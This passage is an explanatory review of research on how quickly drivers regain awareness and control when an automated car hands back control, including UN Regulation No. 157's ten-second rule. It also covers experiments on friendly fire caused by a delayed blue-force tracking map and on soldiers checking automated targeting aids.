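Knodler and colleagues conclude that six seconds is sufficient, but they acknowledge that their alert was specific and that future studies should test nonspecific warnings. The alert may not fully explain the large difference from the 47% in Vlakveld's simulator, because some of Knodler's hazards were in plain view, such as roadworks or a car that pulled out and stopped. Their comparison group also used the automation, so the result shows that the tasks did little harm when drivers had this alert, but not that six seconds restored the awareness of a manual driver.

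Specific alerts also make a glance weaker evidence that the driver anticipated the hazard, because a driver who has just seen a picture of a crossing will look for it whether or not they would have thought of it themselves. This may not matter for road safety, as long as the driver looks. It matters much more for overrides, because an alert can only include hazards that the car's sensors or maps can identify. If the system has missed the parked lorry, the driver has to find it without a hint, like the drivers who heard only a tone.

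### "As good as a manual driver" and "good enough"

Samuel and colleagues studied how long drivers who had been out of the loop took to catch up with drivers who had been in control all along. This is a sensible way to measure automation's effect on the driver, because both groups face the same hazards in the same simulator. But the result depends on who the manual drivers are. An 18-year-old who matches other young drivers after eight seconds has caught up with a group known to be weak at finding hidden hazards.

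In the 2015 clips, attentive people whose only job was to look for hazards still failed to look at about a third of them. Even a driver who fully regained that level after using the automation would be an unreliable safeguard if avoiding a collision depended on finding every hazard. The acceptable detection rate depends on how often someone actually steps out, how bad the collision would be, and whether the car can brake by itself when the driver hasn't noticed the hazard.

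Requiring drivers to anticipate hazards as well as a manual driver does can also be too strict. If a car drives more safely than a person for most of a trip, a few seconds of poorer anticipation after each handover might be acceptable. The designer can reduce the risk by choosing where the handover takes place. In Vlakveld's 2018 study, the requests were timed so that drivers took over at a latent hazard. This timing is useful for testing anticipation, but a latent hazard is a bad place to hand over control in ordinary driving.

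A car that can plan the handover can give far more than eight seconds' notice, whereas in an emergency the driver has only the time left before the collision. In a web-based experiment, Tan and Zhang's *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness* gave 31 people between 6 and 60 seconds' notice of a motorway exit and found benefits to awareness with notice of 16 seconds or more. Preparing for an exit is a different task from looking behind a parked lorry, so this doesn't contradict the eight-second figure, but it shows that drivers can benefit from more time.

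## How quickly drivers take back control, and how much time cars give them

Most takeover experiments study sudden problems, such as a crashed vehicle in the lane, rather than planned handovers, such as one before a motorway exit. Many vary the time budget to find out how much warning drivers need.

### A takeover step by step

*"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an influential early experiment in a BMW simulator. The 32 drivers, all BMW employees, did a visual search task on a tablet while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch the road. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident straight ahead, just as a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the drivers had five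 seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and half had seven. They could brake to a standstill or move into the middle lane, which was empty, but they had to check the mirrors and the blind spot to know that.

| Average time | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes reach the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Hands touch the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate steering or braking | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
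| Time then left before the accident | 2.9 s | 4.1 s |

Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate only if the driver turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Smaller inputs merely steady the car. Many later experiments adopted the same limits.

The drivers given seven seconds acted 0.8 seconds later than those given five, which left them 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. They braked less often and changed lanes more often. In the five-second group, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Most of the drivers who changed lanes looked in the side mirror, but few in either group looked over their shoulder. Gold and colleagues write that both groups could have had collisions if there had been a car in the blind spot.

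A second group drove the same route by hand and came upon the same accident without a warning tone. They handled it far more smoothly. With five seconds to react, their peak acceleration averaged 2.9 m/s², compared with 6.8 m/s² for the drivers who had been using the tablet. With seven seconds, the averages were 1.8 and 5.7 m/s². The tablet users therefore swerved or braked about twice as hard with seven seconds as the manual drivers did with five, so two extra seconds did not make up for having had their attention off the road.

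The groups were small, with 15 and 13 tablet users in the final analysis and 5 and 8 manual drivers. Acceleration did not differ statistically significantly between tablet users given five seconds and those given seven. The experiment is good evidence that distracted drivers did worse than manual ones, but weaker evidence about how much two more seconds help.

Seven seconds has since become a common time budget in experiments with distracted drivers, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). But Gold and colleagues tested no budget longer than seven seconds, and drivers given that long still performed worse than the manual group. In *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles*, Gold and Bengler later described the result as support for budgets of more than seven seconds. The result also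 does not confirm the seven seconds of viewing time from Lu's traffic clips, because Lu's participants spent that time only looking, while Gold's drivers had to put down a task, look, decide and get past an obstacle.

### Two, five and eight seconds

Gold's car gave up control when the driver steered or braked. Mok, Johns and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency, Automation Off*, studied a harsher case, in which the automation failed two, five or eight seconds before a hazard while the 30 participants were watching a video. Few drivers with two seconds got past the hazard safely, but most with five or eight seconds did.

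In an earlier version of the experiment, 27 people had no video to watch and mostly watched the road. The car was doing about 72 km/h when it announced that the automation was off, just before a bend where roadworks closed one lane. Three of the nine drivers who had two seconds to take control left their lane, and one of them drove into oncoming traffic. All 18 drivers who had five or eight seconds stayed between the pylons.

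Five seconds was enough in Mok's experiment but looked too short in Gold's, mainly because the tasks were different. Mok's drivers were going more slowly and had to follow a marked path. They did not have to choose between braking and changing lanes or check whether another car was beside them, so they could pass the test with good steering and very little knowledge of the traffic.

Small groups also make success look more certain than it is. If one in four drivers would fail with five seconds' warning, a group of nine would still have about a 7.5% chance of containing no failures, which is too high to treat nine successes as proof that a time budget is safe.

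### Average takeover times across 129 studies

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Near the fast end, people braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. At the slow end, the car counted down from 60 seconds and people took over after almost 20.

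Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study to find out what makes drivers take back control faster or slower. The table gives the average change in mean takeover time.

| Change in the conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
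| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request given, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound are rough because each comes from five or fewer studies. A statistical model of all 520 averages supported most of the main effects. In that model, a driver who hears a warning in an urgent situation while doing a visual task takes 2.15 seconds to take back control. This time rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device, or to 2.58 seconds if the driver has to account for other road users.

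Handheld devices have a large effect because drivers have to move their arms back to a driving position. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. They recommend that drivers not be allowed to use handheld devices when an urgent takeover is possible.

Practice makes many published takeover times look too optimistic. Drivers responded a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. A driver whose car has driven itself without trouble for months is more like a participant facing a first request. Laboratory volunteers also know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen.

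Almost all of the evidence comes from simulators. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, count three studies on public roads and two on test tracks among the 129. A driver in a simulator is in less danger if they respond slowly, which could lengthen takeover times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from another study of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. That average can't simply replace the simulator figure, because a driver watching the road should respond sooner than one busy with a tablet.

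Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot be used to set a safe time budget. The slowest takeovers cause the collisions, and an average is a poor guide to those. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded. The analysis covers only how soon people acted, not whether they acted well.

### Ability and motivation

Takeover times are easy to misread because they depend strongly on the time budget. Drivers given more time take longer to respond because they have less reason to hurry, though they are no less able to respond quickly. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala drew for ordinary braking, between a driver's ability to react quickly and their motivation to do so. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the pedals.

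Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed earlier experiments before running their own. The earlier experiments most often gave drivers 3, 4, 6 or 7 seconds to take over, and drivers took an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. On average, they used about two-fifths to half of the time available, so estimates of how long people need could range from about one second to three, depending on how much time the experiment allowed.

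Eriksson and Stanton then studied takeovers that were not urgent. In a simulator, 26 drivers travelled at about 113 km/h while either watching the system or reading a newspaper, and received requests to take over although nothing was wrong on the road. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to a summary in Claims Journal. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more.

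The 25.7 seconds is no better a measure of how much time drivers need than the one second from the urgent experiments. Drivers with no deadline have time to check the situation, but they may also finish a paragraph and fold the newspaper before looking up, and the takeover time alone cannot separate checking from dawdling. The urgent experiments come closer to measuring how fast people can move, but they cut short the checking that people would do if they could.

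The findings on age fit this account. Older people have slower simple reactions, yet Zhang and colleagues found that age made no consistent difference to takeover time, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. They suggest older drivers may compensate by being more cautious, for example by taking over promptly when there is no need to or by becoming less absorbed in another task.

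Drivers do not always respond more slowly when they have more time. Among the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, one found average takeover times of 1.75 and 1.79 seconds with budgets of four and seven seconds. Another tested budgets from 3 to 15 seconds, and takeover time rose from 2.07 to 3.47 seconds at a budget of 11 seconds, then fell to 3.08 at 15. Drivers probably stop taking longer once they have done all the checking they want.

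Designers can therefore make a car worse by treating a short takeover time as a sign of success. In Gold's experiment, cutting the time budget from seven seconds to five shortened the average takeover time from 2.9 to 2.1 seconds, but it also left less time for the manoeuvre and led to more braking and fewer mirror checks. Gold and Bengler point out that a driver who steers or brakes has not necessarily assessed the situation correctly. A person can brake simply because a tone has sounded. The young drivers in the latent-hazard experiments needed eight seconds to search for hidden dangers as well as manual drivers did, but they probably had their hands on the wheel long before then.

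### Steering takes longer to settle

Drivers may keep correcting the steering long after they have taken over. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, reports that Merat and colleagues (2014) found drivers could take up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car after a period of automation. They did so sooner when they expected the handover.

Pampel and colleagues looked for the same effect in a different way. Their simulated car drove itself through a traffic jam at about 64 km/h, the jam cleared, and control passed to the driver either 5 or 50 seconds after the request. Drivers could not take over early, as they can in most experiments, so everyone in a condition had the same time to prepare, regardless of motivation. The team recorded speed and lane position in five-second blocks for the next minute.

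After the five-second handover, drivers who had not been playing a game took up to 25 seconds to settle into a steady position in the lane. Oddly, drivers who had been playing Tetris on a tablet were not similarly unsteady. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept them alert, or that the others had been turning the wheel to try to switch off the automation. The study had only 16 participants, who each did all four drives, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

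Drivers still have some control of the car during these 25 or 40 seconds. Small corrections within a lane are rarely dangerous on a quiet motorway, and the measured time depends on how steady the experimenter requires the car to be. The delay matters when the driver has to do something difficult straight away. In Gold's scenario, the lane change came two or three seconds after the request, while drivers were still getting used to the wheel.

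### A time budget for slow drivers

Researchers at the University of Southampton concluded that designers should look at the whole range of takeover times instead of the average (*'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

Liang and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment in which young drivers were having a phone conversation in dense traffic when they received an urgent request. Their mean takeover time was 3.66 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. Takeover times tend to have a long tail of slow responses, so a lognormal distribution is a reasonable assumption. This means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, whose standard deviation σ and mean μ come from the two published figures:

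σ² = ln(1 + (1.24/3.66)²) ≈ 0.109, so σ ≈ 0.330

μ = ln(3.66) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.243

In a bell curve, 99% of values lie below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. The takeover time that only 1% of drivers exceed is therefore:

e^(1.243 + 2.326 × 0.330) ≈ 7.5 seconds

| Share of drivers who have responded | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 s |
| 95% | 6.0 s |
| 99% | 7.5 s |
| 99.9% | 9.6 s |

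With five seconds between the request to take over and the collision, about 13% of these drivers would not have started to steer or brake before impact. With seven seconds, the share would be a little under 2%. With 7.5 seconds, it would still be 1%, so if 100,000 cars each made one such request a year, about 1,000 drivers would respond too late.

Drivers also need time to complete the manoeuvre, and Liang and colleagues call this extra time the takeover buffer. They describe an experiment that compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, in which four was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate. Adding four seconds to 7.5 gives 11.5 seconds. At 120 km/h the car covers about 380 metres in that time, so its sensors, its map or a message from another vehicle would have to reveal the problem from that far away.

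The original experiment gave drivers a budget of seven seconds, so nobody could have been observed taking over safely after 7.5. The tail of the curve behind this estimate is therefore extrapolated from people who responded sooner, and adding more participants would not fix that. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers generally leave non-responders out of the average. The curve was also fitted to alert volunteers, so it does not describe drivers who have fallen asleep.

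Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed amount of time suits every driver and situation. They propose that the car use sensors to track where the driver is looking and what their hands are doing, predict how long that driver will need in the current traffic, and then add a buffer. A driver holding a phone would get an earlier request to take over than one watching the road.

The proposal has two difficulties. Takeover time depends partly on how much time the car gives, so a prediction based on drivers who had seven seconds may be wrong for a driver who gets twelve. The car can also give more time only if it detects the problem early enough. If a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, the car cannot give a slow driver another five seconds. Prediction is more useful for problems the car can detect well in advance, or for deciding when to slow down beforehand because the driver seems unready.

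Liang and colleagues' estimate of the buffer is also less certain than it looks. They subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended budget in ten studies and got an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But buffers in individual studies ranged from about 4 to 12 seconds, and they depend heavily on which budgets the experimenters chose to test, as the recommendations show.

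### Whether too much time does harm

Short time budgets are dangerous, but Liang and colleagues think budgets can also be too long. They describe the relation between time budget and outcome as an inverted U, in which results improve as the budget grows beyond the driver's takeover time, then peak and slowly decline. The outcome includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety. A driver who gets a request long before anything is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

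Liang and colleagues propose this curve qualitatively, without fitting it to data, and set out the experiments needed to measure it. Studies of short time budgets support the rising side well, but there is much less evidence for the decline.

Eight of the eleven example studies recommend the longest time budget they tested, or a longer one. Because their best results came at the longest budget, these experiments cannot show what would happen with more time. Gold and colleagues tested five and seven seconds and suggested at least seven. Two other teams compared four with seven seconds and chose seven, and a team that tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds chose 15.

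Only three of the eleven studies tested a time budget longer than the one they recommended. One was Mok's experiment without the video, in which drivers given eight seconds steered as well as those given five and felt more comfortable. Some of the drivers given eight seconds were puzzled at first because they couldn't yet see the roadworks, which gives some support to the worry about false alarms. Wan and Wu compared the widest range, from 3 to 60 seconds. They judged ten seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover and found no significant gain in safety from longer budgets, which suggests that safety levels off rather than declines.

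Pampel and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing a 5-second handover with a 50-second one. In the first minute of manual driving, drivers averaged about 103 km/h after the long handover and 98 km/h after the short one, though the difference faded towards the end of the minute. The researchers interpret the higher speed as a sign of better awareness, because the jam had cleared and drivers with more notice adapted to the open road sooner. Higher speed isn't always better driving, but nothing suggests that the extra 45 seconds did harm, and overall lane keeping did not differ significantly.

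Liang and colleagues report that older drivers in another experiment preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15, and the web-based study of motorway exits also found benefits from longer notice. Together, the results suggest that more time stops helping at some point, which depends on the task. They do not show that too long a time budget makes drivers less safe.

Drivers might still ignore early requests in everyday use. No participant in these experiments spent months with a car that issued them. If most of the requests turned out to be unnecessary, drivers might learn to wait for a second warning, which a single simulator session would not reveal. Frequent unnecessary requests would cause this, though, and a car could avoid much of it by telling the driver what lies ahead and how far away it is.

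### The ten-second rule for automated cars

The most important legal figure is the ten seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 gives drivers to take back control. The regulation governs cars that keep their own lane and speed on motorways while the driver does something else. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it in 2020 for speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h but kept the ten-second rule.

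The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver, and must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights flashing. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, but may start at once if a serious fault makes it unsafe to keep driving.

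The car therefore has to wait ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. This figure does not establish that drivers regain awareness in ten seconds, although it agrees with some of the research. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 17 studies that considered ten seconds enough time, while another review of eleven studies regarded anything under seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver.

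The driver usually has more than ten seconds before the car reaches a problem identified in advance, such as the end of the stretch where it can drive itself. The car must signal the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s², the usual upper limit for the manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The signal therefore has to come about 19 seconds and 520 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, 14 seconds and 200 metres are enough.

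A sudden obstacle doesn't leave that much time, so the regulation requires the car itself to brake or steer when a collision is imminent, either to avoid it or to make it less severe. A car that relied on a driver to look up from a tablet and handle the accident in Gold's study within five seconds would not meet this requirement.

The fallback makes a slow takeover much less dangerous, because a car stopping on a motorway is still a hazard but a smaller one than a car that nobody is controlling. By the lognormal estimate above, fewer than one driver in a thousand would take longer than ten seconds in an urgent case. With no urgency, some drivers who were reading a newspaper in Eriksson and Stanton's study took more than twenty seconds. Under the regulation, their car would already have been slowing down.

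The ten-second waiting period gives less protection against drivers who respond too soon. A driver who steers two seconds after the demand can end the period with eight seconds unused, and may have looked in only one mirror. Pampel's car prevented this by keeping control for the full 5 or 50 seconds, but a real car that did the same would also prevent a driver from steering away from a danger that its sensors had missed.

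## The combat experiment with a ten-second lag on the position display

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) reports that volunteers fired on their own side much more often when their map of friendly positions ran ten seconds late. The experiment tested combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friend, enemy or neutral. The ten seconds here are the data age, or how old the displayed information was when a person saw it, whereas the ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157 are time for a driver to respond.

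### Two ways to mark a friend

Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 US battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War and, on a preliminary count, about 11% of the 115 in the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004). On the fourth day of the 2003 war, US A-10 aircraft attacked a company of US Marines. A Marine air controller south of the company had called in the strike, believing no unit was farther north than his own.

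Armies have tried two kinds of electronic aid to prevent friendly fire. With an identify-friend-or-foe device, the shooter sends a coded signal to the target, and a transponder on a friendly target sends back the right reply. One American system for vehicles completed this exchange in less than a second. A blue-force tracker collects the positions of friendly units, usually from GPS, and shows them on a map. Its name comes from the military habit of marking one's own side in blue.

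The two aids fail in different ways. Bryant (2009) points out in *Combat Identification (15au)* that a missing reply proves very little, because the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. A tracker can show friends who are out of sight, but its map is only as current as the last network update. For this reason Plavcan, who worked on the US Army's tracker, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that blue-force tracking was not true friend-or-foe identification.

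### Guarding a checkpoint in a video game

Bryant and Smith, who worked for Canada's defence research agency, recruited 24 volunteers from its staff and from universities. The volunteers played a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified version of the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. They stayed in one place and aimed with the mouse while simulated soldiers appeared one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in their weapons and uniforms, whether they walked upright or crouched, and whether they were aiming their rifles. In each block of trials, a friend and an enemy took the same path at different times, so the volunteers couldn't tell them apart by path alone.

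Bryant and Smith told participants that the enemy planned to attack an orphanage and instructed them to stop every enemy as quickly as possible. They stressed the urgency because people in earlier pilot studies had held their fire too often for fear of shooting friends. The error rates therefore partly reflect this pressure to shoot and are a poor guide to how often real soldiers would fire on friends.

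Each person did one block without any aid, one with a rifle-mounted identification device and one with a hand-held tracker, in an order that varied from person to person. To use the rifle device, participants aimed at a figure and pressed a key, and a light turned blue if the figure was a friend. Another key called up the tracker, a map on which blue dots marked the current positions of friendly soldiers. Bryant and Smith counted firing on an enemy as a hit and firing on a friend as a false alarm. They included shots that missed by up to about a metre because they wanted to know whom people chose to shoot.

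Both aids significantly increased hits and reduced false alarms, and neither was significantly better than the other. Bryant and Smith plot the average rates without printing the numbers, so the differences given here are rough estimates from their test statistics. With an aid, participants hit about 10 percentage points more of the enemies and fired on about 8 percentage points fewer of the friends than with no aid.

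The first experiment tested both devices under ideal conditions. Every friend had a working transponder and there were no civilians, so an unlit lamp always meant an enemy. The map was always up to date, whereas in the second experiment it lagged by ten seconds.

### The same task with a late map

Another 24 volunteers took part in the second experiment, and Bryant and Smith discarded one person's data because of poor overall performance. Everyone had the map throughout and did four blocks in the same order. The map was live in the first and last blocks and ran ten seconds late in the second and third. Nobody told participants about the delay in the second block, but they knew about it in the third.

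Hits stayed above 90% in every block. False alarms rose sharply in both blocks with the late map and fell back when the map was live again. The size of the rise follows approximately from the published test of whether the four blocks differed. Its result, F = 9.89, compares the spread of the four block averages with the random variation in people's scores, which was 0.025. With 23 people and four blocks, the squared distances of the block averages from the overall average add up to:

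9.89 × 0.025 × 3 / 23 ≈ 0.032

The two live blocks did not differ significantly from each other, and nor did the two late ones. If each pair shared a single rate, every block would lie half the difference away from the overall average. The four squared distances would then add up to the square of the difference, which gives:

√0.032 ≈ 0.18

The delayed map therefore raised the rate of firing on friends by about 18 percentage points, more than twice the reduction the live map produced in the first experiment.

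Practice or tiredness is unlikely to have caused the rise, even though everyone did the blocks in the same order. The last block, which was live, had a false-alarm rate close to that of the first live block. Steady improvement or growing fatigue would have made those two rates differ.

The fixed order is a bigger problem for the finding that a warning did not help. False alarms were almost the same with and without the warning (p = 0.82), but participants always did the warned block after the unwarned one. By then they may have been more tired, or still following a habit formed during the unannounced lag. The comparison was also imprecise enough that, by the same kind of calculation, the warning could have raised or lowered the false-alarm rate by eight or nine points. The data do rule out the possibility that the warning made the late map nearly as good as the live one.

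The main result has held up in one further experiment. *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking* (Bryant, 2013) added civilians to the simulation and tested 24 people. A ten-second lag again made them significantly more likely to fire on friends, but it did not affect how often they fired on civilians, which makes sense because the map never showed civilians. The live map still helped, though less than in the earlier experiments.

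### Why an old position misleads

Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in ten seconds. Suppose a friendly soldier walks along a wall to a doorway, where the participant first notices him. The participant calls up the map and finds no blue dot at the doorway, because the dot is still 14 metres back along the wall. If the map were live, the missing dot would mean that the figure was an enemy, but with a ten-second lag there is usually no dot beside a moving figure, whichever side the figure is on.

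The position error grows with speed. Soldiers in the simulated patrol described in *Development of a multidimensional military readiness assessment* march at 1.6 metres per second, so a ten-second lag would put them 16 metres from their displayed position. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h would be about 140 metres away.

A late map mostly makes friends look like enemies, which explains why false alarms rose while hits stayed high. It can also make an enemy look like a friend, if the enemy is standing where a friend was ten seconds ago. This was probably rare in the simulation, since only one figure was in view at a time. It could happen more often on a crowded battlefield, and soldiers might then spare enemies. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, found the same one-sided pattern with a rifle-mounted device. Changes in the device's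 reliability affected how many friends soldiers shot but not how many threats they missed.

Warning participants about the lag might do little good, because it would tell them only that the friend was now within about 14 metres of the dot. To use the map well, they would have to judge which way the dot was moving and estimate where it would be ten seconds later, all with an armed figure in view. It was easier to put the map away and judge by uniform, weapon and gait, as people without an aid had done in the first experiment.

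Participants apparently did not do this consistently. In the first experiment, people without an aid had a false-alarm rate about 8 points higher than people with a live map, whereas the late map added about 18 points. A late map may be worse than no map. That would fit automation bias, since participants could see the uniform and weapon that contradicted the map. But this comparison is between two groups of people, and the second experiment had no block without a map to test it directly.

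Ten seconds was a short lag by the standards of the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in Iraq in 2003, troops' own positions appeared on their digital maps within 10 to 15 seconds, but those of other friendly forces took several minutes. A person can walk 250 metres in three minutes. Bryant and Smith chose ten seconds partly because military exercises had treated it as a target for timely updates. Their results suggest that ten seconds is too long for a soldier deciding whether to shoot a particular person, although it may be adequate for a commander who wants to know which village a platoon is in.

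Another Canadian study supports that distinction. In *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers* (Ho, Tombu and colleagues, 2019), 36 people each led a small unit in a simulator to find and support another force under attack. Those with a tracker engaged the enemy faster, and an inaccurate tracker did not harm their performance. The inaccuracy may not have been a lag, so this does not contradict Bryant and Smith. But it shows that people can still use an imperfect map to find a friendly force, a task in which a misplaced dot does much less harm.

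A better display could show the age of each dot. Position reports from SitX, a commercial tracking product, include the time as well as the location, so a device could fade old dots or draw a growing circle around them to show how far the soldier may have moved. Bryant and Smith tested only a general warning that the map was ten seconds late, which left participants to work out what the delay meant for each figure.

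### Poorer judgement or greater readiness to fire

People may fire on more friends because they have become worse at telling friends from enemies or because they have become more willing to shoot at anyone. Signal detection theory uses a separate score to measure each of these changes.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how well someone tells the two groups apart. Response bias, written c, measures their general tendency to fire. Both start by converting the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA into z-scores, which locate a percentage on a bell curve. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, 95% has a z-score of about 1.64, and 5% has one of about −1.64. Then:

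d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = 0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A d′ of 0 means that someone fires on friends as often as on enemies. In this form, a positive c means readiness to fire and a negative c means reluctance. Many textbooks put a minus sign in front of the formula for c, which reverses its meaning. Bryant and Smith print the minus sign too, but they describe positive values as a tendency to treat targets as enemies, and their results make sense only if positive values mean that.

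To illustrate the scores with invented numbers, suppose a group hits 95% of enemies with either map, but its false alarms rise from 5% to 20% when the map is late.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live map | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Late map | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

The group has become worse at telling friends from enemies, which lowers d′, and readier to fire, which shifts c. If hits stay the same, d′ falls by twice as much as c shifts.

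Bryant and Smith's participants did not follow this pattern. Their bias towards firing rose significantly, by about 0.66 if estimated in the same way as the false alarms. If hits had stayed the same, d′ would have fallen by about 1.3. But the measured d′ did not change significantly, and the published statistics are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.7 between the live and late blocks. The two results are compatible only if hits also rose, so participants probably fired more at both enemies and friends when the map was late.

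This would happen if people kept using the same rule. Someone who shoots whenever there is no dot beside the figure will shoot nearly everyone once the dots lag behind. In signal detection theory, this counts mainly as a change in bias, even though a fault in the map caused it and the person's attitude to shooting hasn't changed.

The late map could still have made people worse at telling friends from enemies, because the d′ scores varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a fall of half a point. The scores are also unreliable when people do very well, because hitting every enemy or sparing every friend gives an infinite z-score, which researchers must replace with an arbitrary finite one. Bryant and Smith do not explain how they handled this.

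The bias scores were also unstable. With a live map, participants leaned towards firing in the first experiment but showed little bias, or a slight reluctance to fire, in the second. Bryant and Smith conclude that bias probably depends on more than the type of aid. The rise in false alarms is firmer evidence than either score.

### Data age and thinking time

The ten seconds were a delay in the position data, and participants did not have to wait that long before they could shoot. Nobody tested whether those who thought for longer did worse. The experiment therefore cannot support an upper limit on how long a person should deliberate before firing, although some people have cited it as evidence for one.

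Bryant and Smith did not analyse response times. Participants gave no sign of when they first noticed a figure, so the time from its appearance to the shot would have included both noticing it and deciding whether to shoot. Bryant and Smith also call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary" and expected to test longer and shorter delays. Because the experiment compared only delays of zero and ten seconds, it cannot show at what point between them the harm begins.

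The map also stays ten seconds behind no matter how long someone watches it. Watching for longer could help, because a participant who waited ten seconds would see the blue dot arrive at the doorway where the figure had stood. If the lag implied any limit on deliberation time, it would be a minimum for anyone relying on the map alone. But waiting is risky, since the figure may be an enemy who fires first.

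Thinking time does make data older when a person looks once and then puts the map away. The age of the information at the moment of firing is then:

age at firing = lag of the display + time since the last look

A soldier who glances at a live map, studies the figure for ten seconds and then shoots is using a position that is ten seconds old, as old as one just read from the delayed map. This is the best argument for linking the experiment to deliberation. But the soldier can get up-to-date information without thinking for less time, by looking at the live map again just before firing or by using a rifle-mounted device that checks the target at that moment. Bryant and Smith's participants could call up the hand-held map whenever they liked. The first experiment did not record when they looked or for how long, so even with the live map the age of the information behind each shot is unknown.

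## Checking automated targeting advice under time pressure

The late map showed people old positions, and they had to work out for themselves who was standing in the doorway. Other aids identify the figure for the soldier or recommend whether to fire. To override that advice, the soldier has to suspect that it is wrong and find evidence against it. More time should make this easier, but how much it helps depends on what the soldier can check and how much they trusted the aid to begin with.

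### Three or four seconds on a rifle range

Kogler tested a rifle-mounted aid with live ammunition. Twelve US military police soldiers fired at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each run had ten enemy and five friendly targets, and the two kinds differed only in camouflage pattern. A target stayed up for three to four seconds or until the soldier hit it. While it was up, the soldier could press a switch on the rifle and hear either "friend" three times or "unknown".

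The soldiers shot without an aid, with an aid that recognised all five friends, and with one that recognised three and labelled the other two "unknown". They also wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the darkest setting was close to dusk.

Both the aid's reliability and the darkness of the goggles affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the darkness also changed how much the reliability mattered. Kogler had expected querying a target to slow the soldiers down, but it made no practical difference to their average reaction time. Trained soldiers can therefore fit a query into three or four seconds. The experiment did not vary the time available, so it does not show whether they can also check the answer that quickly.

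A soldier who used the weaker aid to query all 15 targets would hear "unknown" 12 times, for ten enemies and two friends. An "unknown" target was therefore an enemy 83% of the time, compared with 67% for a target picked at random. That is useful, but a soldier who fired at every "unknown" would still shoot two of the five friends. To avoid shooting them, the soldier had to check the camouflage, which was harder to see through dark goggles.

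People do not seem to adjust well to how reliable an automated aid is. Kogler describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which Dzindolet and colleagues asked college students to find camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated detector that was right 60%, 75% or 100% of the time. The students relied on the detector too heavily more often than too lightly, even when it was right only 60% of the time, and they were not especially sensitive to the differences in reliability.

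### Telling people how reliable the aid is

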